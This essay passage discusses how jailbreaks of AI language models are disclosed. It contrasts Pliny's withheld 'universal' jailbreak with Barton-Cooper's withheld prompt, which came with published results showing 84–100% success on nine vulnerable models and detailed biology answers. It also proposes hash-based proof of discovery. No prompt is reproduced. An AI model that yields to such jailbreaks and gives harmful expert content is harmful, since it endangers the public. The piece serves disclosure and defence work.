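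Software security has the same difficulty with shared code. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares a group of flaws disclosed in October with the one Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system in 2008, which many companies had to repair together. She expects more such cases as people use AI to search the same widely used code. When a disclosure involves more parties, it is more likely that one of them will leak it or fall behind.

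Keeping quiet about a jailbreak doesn't protect anyone for long if other people can find it too. If the chance that someone else discovers it is 10% each month, the chance over a year is 72%. For example, Barton-Cooper's jailbreak was a new combination of techniques that were all already public, and Pliny independently developed one with similar techniques.

In July 2026 Pliny announced a supposedly universal jailbreak but said it would be withheld. This brought Pliny some of the attention of a full post without giving attackers the prompt. No developer appears to have publicly confirmed or disputed the method by early December, and there is no public record of a fix. Pliny may have reported it privately under an NDA, kept it secret from everyone or been mistaken about how well it worked, and outsiders can't tell which.

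Barton-Cooper also withheld the prompt but published much more evidence, including the number of requests, the scoring method and separate results for 23 models from seven companies. On the nine most vulnerable models, the jailbreak succeeded in 84% to 100% of tests. An expert biologist read some of the answers and found them detailed, though sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong. Affected developers could ask for the full prompt. Some had fixed the flaw by then, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable.

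Readers can judge that claim far better than Pliny's, although they still have to trust Barton-Cooper's tests. The detail also helps attackers, who can use a list of vulnerable models to choose where to try first. Barton-Cooper decided that the warning was worth the risk, partly because the individual techniques were already public.

A finder who wants to reveal even less could prove that they had the method by a certain date by publishing its cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different code, and nobody can practically work backwards from the code to a long, unpredictable text. After the repair, the finder could show the method to a referee, who would recalculate the code and check that it matched. This would establish a date for the credit that many finders want, but it would not show that the method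 worked. Someone the public trusts would have to test the method while the flaw was still open.
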